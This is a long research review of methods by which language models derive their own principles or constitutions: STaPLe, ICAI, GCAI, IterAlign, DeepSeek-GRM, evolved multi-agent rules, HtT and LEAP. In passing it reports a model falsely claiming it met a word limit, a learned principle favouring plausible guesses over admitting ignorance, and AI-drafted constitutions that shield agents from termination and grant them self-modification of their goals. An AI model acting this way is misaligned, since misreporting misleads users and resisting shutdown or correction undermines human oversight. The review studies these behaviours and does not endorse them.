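Each training example contains the prompt x, the first answer y₁, the winning principle z and the winning revision y₂, but not the critique or the reference. Ramji and colleagues then fine-tune the model to maximise log p(y₂, z | x, y₁; θ), which makes the principle and the revision more likely given the prompt and the first answer.

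After training, the model can do the whole sequence in one output without being asked to revise. In one example, a user asked for a blog post about Japan in under 300 words. The trained Llama model wrote more than 300 words and ended the post by claiming it had stayed under the limit. It then named the principle "Conciseness and Clarity" and wrote a version about half as long.

The shorter post met the limit, but it moved the temple Kinkaku-ji, which the first version had correctly placed in Kyoto, into the paragraph about Tokyo. The principle concerned only brevity, and the procedure didn't check whether the revision had introduced other errors.

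The two steps then repeat with the newly trained model and fresh prompts. Because the model has changed, it may generate different principles. Ramji and colleagues ran four rounds, with 50,000 prompts in the first and 10,000 in each later round.

### From thousands of principles to a constitution

The discovery step produces thousands of differently worded principles, too many for a person to read, so Ramji and colleagues also tested a version of STaPLe that groups similar principles before fine-tuning. They converted each principle into an embedding and used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every principle in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than a set distance. This method doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance. The researchers set the distance by hand after looking at the results, and made sure that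 each of the first three rounds left at least 30 groups.

The researchers represented each group of principles by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to all the others. Together, the medoids form the constitution. If "Be concise", "Conciseness and Clarity" and "Use fewer words" formed a group and "Conciseness and Clarity" was the medoid, it would replace the other two in the training examples.

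Llama's constitution has 29 principles, Granite's 35 and Qwen's 49. Many, such as "Transparency and Honesty", "Privacy and Consent" and "Cultural Sensitivity", would fit easily into a human-written document. Others show traces of particular prompts, such as "Recipe Variety" and "Clarify Distinctiveness of Breeds". The principles are also repetitive, and 22 of Qwen's 49 contain the word "clarity" or "clarify".

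Mathematically, clustering restricts the hidden variable to the medoids. Ramji and colleagues found little difference between this restricted version and the original, though the restricted version held up slightly better in the last round for two of the three models. Replacing the medoid with the most common wording in each group made results slightly worse in most cases. Setting the distance automatically, with a search that rewarded varied medoids and tight groups, changed almost nothing.

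These results suggest that the exact wording of a principle matters little, but they don't show whether its content matters. A model might improve simply because it learned to stop, name some goal and rewrite its answer. The researchers could have tested this by training another model on the same revisions with randomly assigned principles, but they did not report such a test.

### Does STaPLe improve answers?

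Ramji and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion weights, all already trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Granite-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They drew equal numbers of prompts from four datasets. HH-RLHF contains conversations with pairs of replies that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains Reddit posts with summaries that people compared. UltraFeedback contains rated answers from several language models, and HotpotQA contains factual questions based on Wikipedia. For the datasets of comparisons, they used the preferred reply as the reference.

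The researchers compared STaPLe with three other methods, including Self-Refine and plain fine-tuning. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its answer through prompts, with no training and no principle. Plain fine-tuning trains the model directly on the 50,000 reference answers from the first round.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) originally dealt with problems that have known answers. A model writes a chain of thought for each problem, and developers train it on the chains that reach the right answer. Where it fails, they show it the answer and have it write reasoning that leads there. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes STaR as an integral part of training self-improving reasoning models. Ramji and colleagues adapted STaR to open-ended requests by running STaPLe's discovery step, then training the model on the best revisions with the principles left out.

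One test was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The table gives the win rate, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Llama | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.9 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Self-Refine | 26.1 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning on references | 26.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| STaR, round 1 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 34.5 |
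| STaPLe, round 1 | 32.2 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| STaR, round 3 | 31.5 | 35.4 | 37.6 |
| STaPLe, round 3 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| STaR, round 4 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| STaPLe, round 4 | 33.4 | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| STaPLe with clustering, round 4 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 39.9 |

Fine-tuning on the reference answers did not help, but training on the models' own revisions helped a good deal, even though those revisions were only somewhat closer to the references. The references are therefore more useful for choosing among a model's attempts than as text to imitate, possibly because some references are no better than what these models could already write.

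Round 1 is the fairest test of the principles because STaR and STaPLe trained on revisions from the same prompts. STaPLe led by about three or four percentage points for every model. By round 4, its lead had narrowed to between 1.6 and 2.8 points. With 805 prompts, one standard error on a win rate near 40% is roughly 1.7 points, so the final lead is modest for any single model, though STaPLe led for all three.

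Some of STaPLe's lead over STaR may come from writing a second answer. Ramji and colleagues say in one place that their STaR baseline trains only on the revised answer, and in another that it also corrects its own first attempt. The lead can be credited to the stated principle alone only if STaR also wrote two answers.

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which GPT-4o scores out of 10. By the fourth round, scores had risen from 7.46 to 7.71 for Llama, 7.83 to 8.04 for Granite and 6.83 to 7.24 for Qwen. Most of the improvement was in the second turn, where the user follows up on the first answer.

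### Which round do the headline figures describe?

The abstract of *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, as published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, gives gains of 8–10% on AlpacaEval, an average of 0.3 on MT-Bench and 19–23% in following principles on IFEval. The main results table shows round 4, and its figures don't quite fit. The abstract matches round 3:

| Gain over the starting model | Abstract | Round 3 | Round 4 |
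|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, percentage points | 8 to 10 | 8.7 to 9.6 | 6.5 to 9.8 |
| MT-Bench, average of three models | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| IFEval principle-following, points above 50% | 19 to 23 | 18.8 to 22.5 | 17.6 to 23.4 |

Elsewhere the paper reports an AlpacaEval gain of 5.3 to 7 points, which corresponds to round 1. Each of these figures is correct for some round, but running all four rounds on Llama raises the score by 6.5 points, not 8 or more.

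The IFEval figure needs more caution. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Ramji and colleagues used the prompts, but instead of checking the answers with a program, they had a judge model, Prometheus, decide whether the trained model's answer or the starting model's answer better reflected the principle that the trained model had named. A score of 50% would mean no difference between the two models.

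The trained model so chooses the standard the judge uses to compare the answers. In one example, a user wanted remarks about the European Central Bank rewritten in a serious tone, without alarmism, and with the words "ink" and "memoirs". Granite's first version left out both words. The model then named the principle "Urgency and Action Steps" and produced a version that included both words but called the situation "a matter of utmost urgency". A judge looking for urgency would prefer the second version partly because of the alarm the user had asked to avoid.

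The comparison with STaR on this test has another bias. The STaR model doesn't state a principle, so the researchers judged its answers by the principle STaPLe had chosen for the same prompt, which only STaPLe's answers were meant to satisfy. STaPLe's lead of 5 to 6.6 points in round 4 shows that its revisions follow their stated principles, but it is weak evidence that its answers are better overall.

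### Why the gains level off

Comparing each round with the previous one shows the slowdown. Prometheus rated Llama's round-1 answers better than the starting model's on 65.6% of IFEval prompts. The figure fell to 58.2% for round 2 against round 1, 54.3% for round 3 against round 2, and 49.4% for round 4 against round 3. In that last comparison, Granite fell to 47.9%, while Qwen was still at 60.8%. Ramji and colleagues suggest using this comparison to decide when to stop, which for Llama and Granite would be after round 3.

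The share of kept examples with a previously unseen principle also fell from round to round, and faster with clustering. By round 4, the constitutions were about half their original size or smaller. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were settling on a stable set of principles.

Some of this slowdown would happen anyway, because round 1 had five times as many prompts as any later round and so had more chances to produce different principles. New principles also become harder to write as a model accumulates them. Rounds 3 and 4 are easier to compare because they used equal numbers of prompts. The constitutions barely changed in size between those rounds, which suggests that they were settling, at least for prompts from these four datasets.

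The selection of training examples may limit progress too. In the first round, the algorithm kept about 28,200 of the 50,000 prompts for Llama, 24,100 for Granite and 30,900 for Qwen. It dropped the rest because the first answer was close enough or because none of the revisions helped. So a model gets no training on the prompts where it most needs a new principle but can't find one. Koh and colleagues describe a similar problem in STaR, which trains too much on examples a model can already solve and too little on hard ones.

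### What "discovery" means here

The models generated the principles themselves, without a list from people or a stronger model. But they had already been trained to be helpful and polite, and may be repeating what they learned there. Bell and colleagues noticed something like this when they ran Self-Refine with a constitution. The model's feedback sometimes didn't follow the constitution and instead used principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model had probably already learned. "Empathy and Compassion" may be a familiar phrase that was useful rather than a new finding about what people want.

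The reference answers determine which of those familiar phrases the algorithm keeps. In the constitutions of Llama and Granite, most training examples fell under principles about conciseness or empathy. Ramji and colleagues think this is probably because the data included TL;DR, where a good summary is short, and HH-RLHF, where people compared replies for harmlessness. Human values enter STaPLe through such comparisons. If the references came from people who preferred blunt, detailed answers, the same algorithm would favour different principles. Ramji and colleagues also warn that someone could choose bad targets and train a model to make its answers worse, which is one reason they want people to review the principles before each round of training.

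Word overlap is a crude way to detect those values. If the reference is "You should tell your sister", the answer "You should not tell your sister" scores 0.91 on ROUGE-L because it contains all five words in order, even though it gives the opposite advice. The answer "Let her know" agrees with the reference but scores 0 because the two share no words.

In practice, the choice of measure made little difference. Ramji and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights that rated each answer against the reference from 1 to 10. After three rounds with clustering, the AlpacaEval win rate for Llama was 35.6% with Phi-4 and 35.7% with ROUGE-L. The corresponding rates were 40.4% and 39.4% for Granite, and 39.5% and 39.8% for Qwen. Direct contradictions are probably rare when a model makes 16 attempts to move an ordinary answer towards the reference, so more shared words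 usually mean a better match.

The measure may still favour some principles for the wrong reasons. Llama's constitution includes "Transparency and Honesty", but it also advises giving "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when direct information is unavailable. SELF-ALIGN's human-written rules called for admitting a lack of knowledge in such cases. On a factual question with a short reference answer, "I don't know" shares no words with the reference, while a guess sometimes does, so the discovery step would reward guessing. Ramji and colleagues did not trace where this principle came from, so this explanation is only likely.

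Every reported score also depends on a model's judgement. GPT-4o graded MT-Bench, a judge model scored AlpacaEval, and Prometheus assessed the principles. No people rated the final answers. The evidence shows that STaPLe produces answers that other models prefer. Those models may favour the same clear, structured and empathetic prose as the models that wrote the principles.

### What later work adds

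No other group appears to have published a replication of STaPLe as of December 2026. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) places it among methods that train models to refine their answers, and describes its principle as derived from the ground truth. The survey lists it beside SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a good second attempt.

Ramji and colleagues did not compare STaPLe with SCoRe, though the comparison would be useful. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) says earlier work showed that reinforcement learning makes self-correction usable and supervised fine-tuning does not. Yet STaPLe uses supervised fine-tuning, and Prometheus preferred the trained models' revisions to their first answers, on the stated principle, in 73% to 83% of cases. The two approaches may be more similar than they sound,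 because Ramji and colleagues argue that STaPLe's update is equivalent, up to a constant, to a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the gain in similarity to the reference.

The same three researchers later did without the reference answer. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), a model attempts maths and physics problems and writes down the general strategies it used, whether or not its answer was correct. The researchers cluster these strategies as STaPLe clusters principles, but store them for retrieval instead of updating the model's weights. Qwen3-32B solved 24.1% of a set of hard olympiad problems with a store that started empty, compared with 18.1% without a store. This shows that a model can write useful strategies without seeing a better answer, at least in subjects where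 the problems have definite solutions. The experiment is not a retest of STaPLe, because the model, the tasks and the use of the principles all differ.

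## From what other evidence can a model derive principles?

STaPLe needs a reference answer for every prompt, and developers often don't have one. They are more likely to have a record of which of two answers people preferred, a set of requests that make a model misbehave, or a score that a program can calculate. Researchers have had models write principles from each of these kinds of evidence, and in one experiment from little more than a written brief.

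### Choices people have already made

Constitutional AI uses principles to choose between answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with recorded choices and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a model to make the same choices.

Let p_o stand for the original choices, c for a constitution, and p_M(c) for the choices that model M makes when it judges the same pairs of answers by c. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) looks for the constitution that achieves

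max agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), where c has at most n principles

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the model makes the recorded choice, so guessing would score about 50%. Nobody can try every possible list of principles, so ICAI uses five steps:

1. A model looks at a pair of answers and the recorded choice, then proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
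2. A clustering program groups principles that have similar embeddings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair and reports whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
5. The program drops principles that mislead the model more often than they help, and those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by right choices minus wrong ones and keeps the top n.

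Suppose there are 100 pairs. A principle that applies to 60 of them, matching people's choice in 40 and contradicting it in 20, scores 40 − 20 = 20. The program would discard a principle that applies to only five pairs, even if it matched people's choice in all five. Of the changes Findeis and colleagues tried, removing the testing and filtering hurt the results most, so a model's first guesses about why people chose an answer are unreliable.

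The researchers tested ICAI on AlpacaEval choices made by people, deriving constitutions from 65 pairs and checking them on 65 others. A model with a constitution agreed with people about as often as a model told to pick the better answer. There was little room to improve, because developers had already trained these models on similar preferences. The researchers then reversed every choice, so that the answer people had rejected counted as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one derived from the reversed data. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. ICAI can therefore recover rules most people would reject, if those rules fit the data.

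Real data contain some of these rules too. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious principles they had selected on about 13,000 choices. A principle favouring the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and 58% from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many backgrounds. In AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of pairs but matched the choice in 73% of those.

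People may have chosen longer answers for their extra information, for example, and probably did not mean to reward padding. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several constitutions can fit the same data equally well.

### The reasons behind the choices

*Beyond Preferences* gives an example of how a choice alone can mislead a model. A user wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely asked what this meant, and an annotator preferred the longer one. A model that saw only the choice might infer that people like detail. In a written explanation, however, the annotator objected to the shorter answer's tone, calling it "a little snarky" and saying that its request to rephrase the question in English seemed dismissive.

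Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), Bell and colleagues' extension of ICAI, uses such explanations. A model turns people's written reasons for their choices into principles, then a program groups the principles and tests how well they predict those choices. A second set of principles comes from a PRISM survey that asked people, before they talked to any of the models, what rules AI should follow. These statements don't come with choices to predict, so GCAI ranks each group by how similar its statements are, as a rough sign of consensus. The final constitution takes half its principles from each source.

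The survey covers concerns that rarely come up in ordinary choices between answers, partly because existing models already avoid many dangers. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the written reasons and 10.7% of the survey statements, and words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% and 11.5%.

Bell and colleagues then recruited 101 people online and showed 51 of them two constitutions of ten principles each, one from GCAI and one from ICAI.

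| Question | Favoured GCAI | Favoured ICAI | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which would you prefer for governing AI in the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community more reasonably accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

For the last three questions, participants rated each constitution separately and the researchers compared the ratings. All 70 comments on the first two questions that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI. Half of the 20 comments favouring ICAI said it would produce more direct answers. ICAI's constitution was mostly about presentation, such as "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration", and none of its ten principles mentioned truth or harm. GCAI's principles included avoiding false or harmful information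 and acting without bias.

This comparison favours GCAI because ICAI worked only from choices, while GCAI had both people's reasons and a separate survey about values. The study therefore can't show how much the reasons helped. Adding the survey principles to ICAI's constitution would have made the test fairer.

The advantage also disappeared when the other 50 participants rated principles one at a time. The two sets received similar ratings, and the clearest difference, on fairness, favoured ICAI. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. Few people would object to "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", but people may object to a constitution that contains only advice of that kind.

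The researchers also trained a Mistral-7B model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. They labelled 37% of the ICAI model's answers as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% for the GCAI model. The two models scored nearly the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. Bell and colleagues still describe the constitutions only as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

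### Failures that a stronger model explains

*IterAlign* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) derives principles from bad answers found by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A base model answers a batch of provocative requests, and GPT-3.5-turbo flags the unacceptable answers. GPT-4 identifies what went wrong and writes principles to prevent it. The base model revises its answers under those principles, and the researchers fine-tune it on the revisions before moving to the next batch.

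GPT-4 writes all the principles in IterAlign, so the method uses a stronger model to train a weaker one. People still set the aims, since they instructed GPT-4 to write rules that improve helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

IterAlign's early principles were broad, such as not supporting harmful or illegal actions. Later ones were narrower, such as "Ensure accuracy in mathematical calculations". One later entry was mostly a comment that a message was neutral because it was "an internal thought", followed by a reminder to be unbiased. IterAlign has no step for removing entries like this, whereas ICAI tests each principle before keeping it.

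The smaller models gained most. With the largest set of red-teaming requests, Llama-2-7B's score on the harmlessness part of the HHH evaluation rose from 62% to 78%, or about nine more correct choices out of 58. Its helpfulness score fell from 68% to 64%. Vicuna-13B's overall score rose only slightly, from 75.6% to 76.5%, and Llama-2-13B-chat's stayed at 83.3%.

The chat model's written answers on TruthfulQA improved more in human ratings, from 28% satisfactory before IterAlign to 56% afterwards. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the training or run significance tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

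They also expect the stronger model's safety to limit what the method can achieve. GPT-3.5-turbo flags bad answers and checks whether the revisions fix them, and in these experiments it found no bad answers after revision. If GPT-3.5-turbo misses a kind of harm, GPT-4 never receives an example of it and the constitution will not cover it.

### Judgements with a known outcome

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used self-generated principles to train a judge. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that explains its scores in words. Given a query and some answers, it writes principles suited to the query, uses them to criticise the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Because the principles are written anew each time, they are closer to SIGMA's rubrics than to a constitution.

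The first experiment tested whether principles help a judge at all. The table shows how often two models picked the better answer on two sets of comparisons.

| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | Self-generated | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Self-generated | 64.0% | 55.8% |
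| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Only Gemma's result on Chat Hard improved with unfiltered principles. For the filtered set, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and kept those that led it to the known correct judgement. Because this filter used the test's answers, the gains from filtered principles show that useful principles exist but don't show that a model can recognise them without help.

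Self-Principled Critique Tuning trains a model to write better principles in two stages. In the first, the model writes principles, criticism and scores several times for each query. For some attempts, the researchers tell the model which answer is best. They discard attempts whose scores disagree with the known preference, along with queries that the model gets right every time, and fine-tune the model on the rest. When the model was told the best answer, it sometimes skipped proper criticism, especially on reasoning tasks.

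The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes new principles and scores, and receives

- +1 if the known best answer gets the highest score;
- −1 otherwise.

When there is only one answer, its score must match the known score exactly. The reward depends only on the scores, so a foolish principle that leads to the right winner earns the same full reward as a sensible one, and the penalty for a wrong winner is also the same for both.

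After training, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times, with new principles each time, and add up the scores. Suppose that in three attempts answer A scores 7, 6 and 8, and answer B scores 7, 7 and 5 (made-up numbers). The answers tie on the first attempt and B wins the second, but A wins overall by 21 to 19. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model to predict which attempts are correct, and they count only the half it rates highest.

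| Attempts per query | Adding all scores | Adding the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

These figures are average accuracies across four benchmarks. Most of the gain comes from the first eight attempts. With all 32 attempts and the filter, the 27-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o's published score of 71.3. The principles contribute to this accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed the step in which the model writes them, accuracy with eight attempts fell from 70.6 to 68.0.

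DeepSeek-GRM is slower than a reward model that only outputs a number, so using it to train other models takes longer. It is also weaker on tasks whose answers can be checked as right or wrong. On a benchmark of these tasks, it scored 59.8, or 63.2 with 32 attempts and the filter, while a conventional reward model that the researchers trained on compatible data scored 66.7. It did better when given a reference answer. Liu and colleagues warn that harmful training data could lead it to repeat or amplify biases, and they want people to keep overseeing it.

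Later work suggests that writing down the criteria solves only part of the problem. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that a judge can give fluent but misleading feedback if its criteria omit an important requirement. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge labels each criterion as a hard rule, such as a word limit, or a principle, such as clarity, and uses the principles to decide only when the hard rules do not settle the matter.

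*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that a judge was more accurate on pairs decided by hard rules than on pairs decided by principles. In one version of the system, 47% of the principle scores for preferred answers were at least 80 out of 100, but so were 28% of those for rejected answers. Researchers have nevertheless applied the DeepSeek method in areas with few hard rules. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Writing-Zero uses it to judge creative writing, where the preferences it learns from are largely a matter of taste.

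### A score for a simulated society

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito et al., 2026) replaces human judgements with a game. Six model-driven agents in two teams move around a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. One team needs wood for a shelter, and the other needs stone and gems for a market. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has contributed least. Agents can gather and deposit materials, send messages, share, steal or attack.

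The researchers score each constitution by how the society performs under it:

S = max(0, 0.5 × P + 0.3 × V − 0.2 × C)

P is the share of building projects completed, V is the share of agents still alive at the end, and C is the amount of conflict. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so V can't exceed 1/3 and the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search starts from hostile rules that instruct agents to sabotage opponents and hoard resources. The researchers give a language model a constitution and its results, the model proposes a revision, and they run the game twice to score the revision. They keep three separate populations of constitutions and copy the best ones between them every five rounds. After 30 rounds, they compare the best constitution with the starting rules, three rules of their own based on being helpful, harmless and honest, and a constitution that Claude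 Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt.

| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Survivors | Conflict | Actions spent on messages or sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Human-designed | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Claude, one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution won almost entirely because its agents built more. Its top rule was that an agent carrying a needed resource should deposit it immediately. Under the human-designed rules, an agent carrying wood might use a turn to announce where it had found the wood, for the sake of honesty. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific rules work better than abstract ones because they let agents predict what others will do without discussing it.

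That conclusion fits this game, but the comparison was uneven. The human-designed constitution had three general rules and was never revised, while the evolved one had gone through dozens of trials. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they reproduce explains how the game works without giving the scoring formula, and includes the statement that there is "no explicit winner". The model revising the evolved rules received the scores and a useful hint, the question "Are agents wasting turns?"

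The score also leaves out much that people might care about, including honesty, fairness and which agents survive. The second evolved rule requires every agent to keep its contribution above that of its lowest teammate, although one agent has to come last and face elimination. The stated reason for the rule against attacking others is that "minimizing conflict protects score". The evolved constitution stayed ahead when Kumar and colleagues varied the weights in the formula, but every version of the formula measured only building, survival and conflict.

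### Rules that agents draft for themselves

In *Can AI agents make law?* (October 2026), Ricaud and Galushko asked models to draft a constitution for a nation of AI agents in a virtual world, with no score that rewarded one rule over another. In each of 40 sessions, one model played several characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. The characters proposed articles, responded to each other's proposals and made final arguments. A "secretary" then wrote the constitution, and the characters voted on it. Six families of models produced 627 clauses in all.

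Nearly all the drafts protected agents from arbitrary termination, and many guaranteed them computing power. Of 49 clauses on agents modifying themselves, 41 made it a right and none banned it. Some extended the right to an agent's own goals and values. Ricaud and Galushko suggest that the models treated self-modification as a kind of learning, the nearest human idea, without considering how the two differ. The clauses on termination were often vague, and only 18 of 86 specified who had the authority to terminate an agent.

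Only 13 of the 40 sessions produced any provisions about humans, and nine of those 13 were among the 20 sessions in which humans could enter the virtual world. This is weak evidence about what models would choose in other circumstances, because the brief was for an "AI Bill of Rights" and listed the rights and obligations of agents, not of humans. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that anyone who wants human accountability in such a document has to ask for it.

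File names also affected the result. The digital rights expert's file came first alphabetically, so its proposals always headed the secretary's list. This expert supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters.

A model's principles thus reflect whatever its designers gave it to explain, maximise or complete. A model explaining past choices can derive a rule that favours padding, and one maximising a score for building can derive a rule that leaves a teammate to be eliminated. Among the researchers behind these studies, only Bell and colleagues asked people whether they would want to live with the resulting rules.

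## How are principles learned from mistakes and retrieved for new problems?

Much of the early work on learning and retrieving principles used problems in mathematics and logic, where a developer can check a model's principles against known right answers. Later work followed the pattern of three methods from 2023 and 2024. Hypotheses-to-Theories keeps the rules that tend to lead to right answers, LEAP draws lessons from wrong answers, and Retrieved In-Context Principles (RICP) selects different lessons for each new question. The experiments mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to how much a current model would gain, but they do show which parts of each method mattered.

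### Keeping the rules that lead to right answers

A model can divide a problem into sensible steps and still fail because it gets one rule wrong. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) examined 100 of GPT-4's answers to problems about family relationships and 100 to base-16 addition problems. Wrong rules contributed to 65% of the errors about family relationships and 81% of the errors in addition.

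Base 16 uses the letters A to F for the numbers ten to fifteen. In one example, a model had to add F55 and 85E in base 16. For the last column it wrote 5 + E = 19. That total is right in decimal, because E stands for 14, but nineteen in base 16 is 13 (one sixteen and three ones). This mistake and two later ones led to the answer 1E19 instead of 17B3.

Hypotheses-to-Theories (HtT) has the model build a library of rules before it meets the test questions. The model works through about 2,000 training problems and states each rule as it uses it. A program then counts n, the number of times a rule appeared, and c, the number of those times the final answer was right. A rule enters the library if

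n ≥ k and c / n ≥ p

The first condition removes rules that are too rare to be useful, and the second removes rules that usually accompany wrong answers. For GPT-4 on family relationships, k was 2 and p was 0.7. As a made-up example, suppose "a brother's son is a nephew" appeared in 40 solutions, 34 of them right. Its ratio would be 0.85, so the program would keep it. If "a sister's grandmother is a great-grandmother" appeared in ten solutions, two of them right, its ratio would be 0.2 and the program would drop it.

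Nobody checks the rules themselves, and a correct rule can appear in a solution that goes wrong elsewhere. So p has to be well below 1, and the counts are reliable only over many problems. The researchers chose k and p by trying several values on a separate set of questions.

For new problems, the library goes into the prompt, and the model has to look up each rule instead of making one up. In the base-16 example, the model found the entry 5 + E = 13 and reached the right answer. Across addition problems in bases 16, 11 and 9, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 78.4%.

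The content of the rules mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rules' conclusions with random ones, leaving false sums in the right format, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 23.7%. Ramji and colleagues reported no such test for STaPLe, and the result may not apply there, because "5 + E = 13" is closer to a table entry than to a general principle, and a false sum does more direct damage than irrelevant advice about clarity.

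HtT also gives early evidence about retrieval, although it uses no embeddings and the model has to find each rule in its own prompt. GPT-4 struggled to find rules in a long, unordered list, so the researchers grouped similar rules by hand and labelled the groups with tags. Before quoting a rule for 5 + E, the model had to write the tags for "no carry", "5" and "E", each of which narrowed the search.

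| GPT-4's prompt | Family relationships | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 50.6% | 57.4% |
| Library, unsorted | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| Library, sorted | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Library, sorted and tagged | 64.3% | 78.4% |

All three libraries contained the same rules, so roughly half of the total gain came from making the rules easier to find. Even with tags, 14 of 100 answers about family relationships were wrong because GPT-4 picked the wrong rule. The approach also works only if the whole library fits in the prompt, and the tasks in these experiments needed no more than about 500 rules.

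### One set of lessons for every question

LEAP, short for Learning Principles, is the method behind the logarithm example. It needs far less data than HtT, because it starts from the few worked examples that a developer would put in the prompt anyway. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used three. The same model carries out every step:

1. It attempts each example 15 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
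2. A program compares the answers with the known one and keeps the wrong attempts.
3. For each wrong attempt, the model sees the faulty working beside the correct solution, explains the error and states a general lesson.
4. The model condenses all the lessons into a short list.

The paper describes a list of about five principles, though the prompt allowed up to eight and the published lists contain eight. The same list then goes into the prompt for every test question, along with the original examples. Producing the list takes about 34 model calls. The researchers also tested the lessons from step 3 without condensing them.

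In the logarithm example, the model's first mistake was to treat the base 1/3 as 3, and the lesson it drew included the definition of a logarithm.

The new question asked for the logarithm of 125√5 to base √5. With or without the lesson, the model began correctly:

125√5 = 5³ × 5^(1/2) = 5^(7/2)

Without the lesson, it continued:

(5^(1/2))^(2n) = 5^n, so 5^n = 5^(7/2) and n = 7/2

It gave 7/2 as its answer. The equations are right, but the power of √5 in them is 2n, which is 7. With the lesson in its prompt, the model first restated the question as asking "to which power we must raise √5", and then wrote:

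(5^(1/2))^7 = 5^(7/2)

This gave the correct answer, 7. The restatement closely follows the lesson's definition. The lesson could apply to a question with a different difficulty because it doesn't mention the fractions or negative powers that caused the original mistake.

### How much did LEAP help with mathematics?

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K (1,319 school-level word problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). The baseline used the same prompt and worked examples, without the principles.

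| Test and prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, examples only | 76.4% | 93.6% | 84.3% | 77.8% |
| GSM8K, with uncondensed lessons | 77.4% | 94.2% | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| GSM8K, with condensed list | 76.6% | 93.8% | 83.8% | 78.7% |
| MATH, examples only | 55.6% | 63.5% | 43.2% | 31.1% |
| MATH, with uncondensed lessons | 56.1% | 64.5% | 42.7% | 29.7% |
| MATH, with condensed list | 56.5% | 64.0% | 43.4% | 30.3% |

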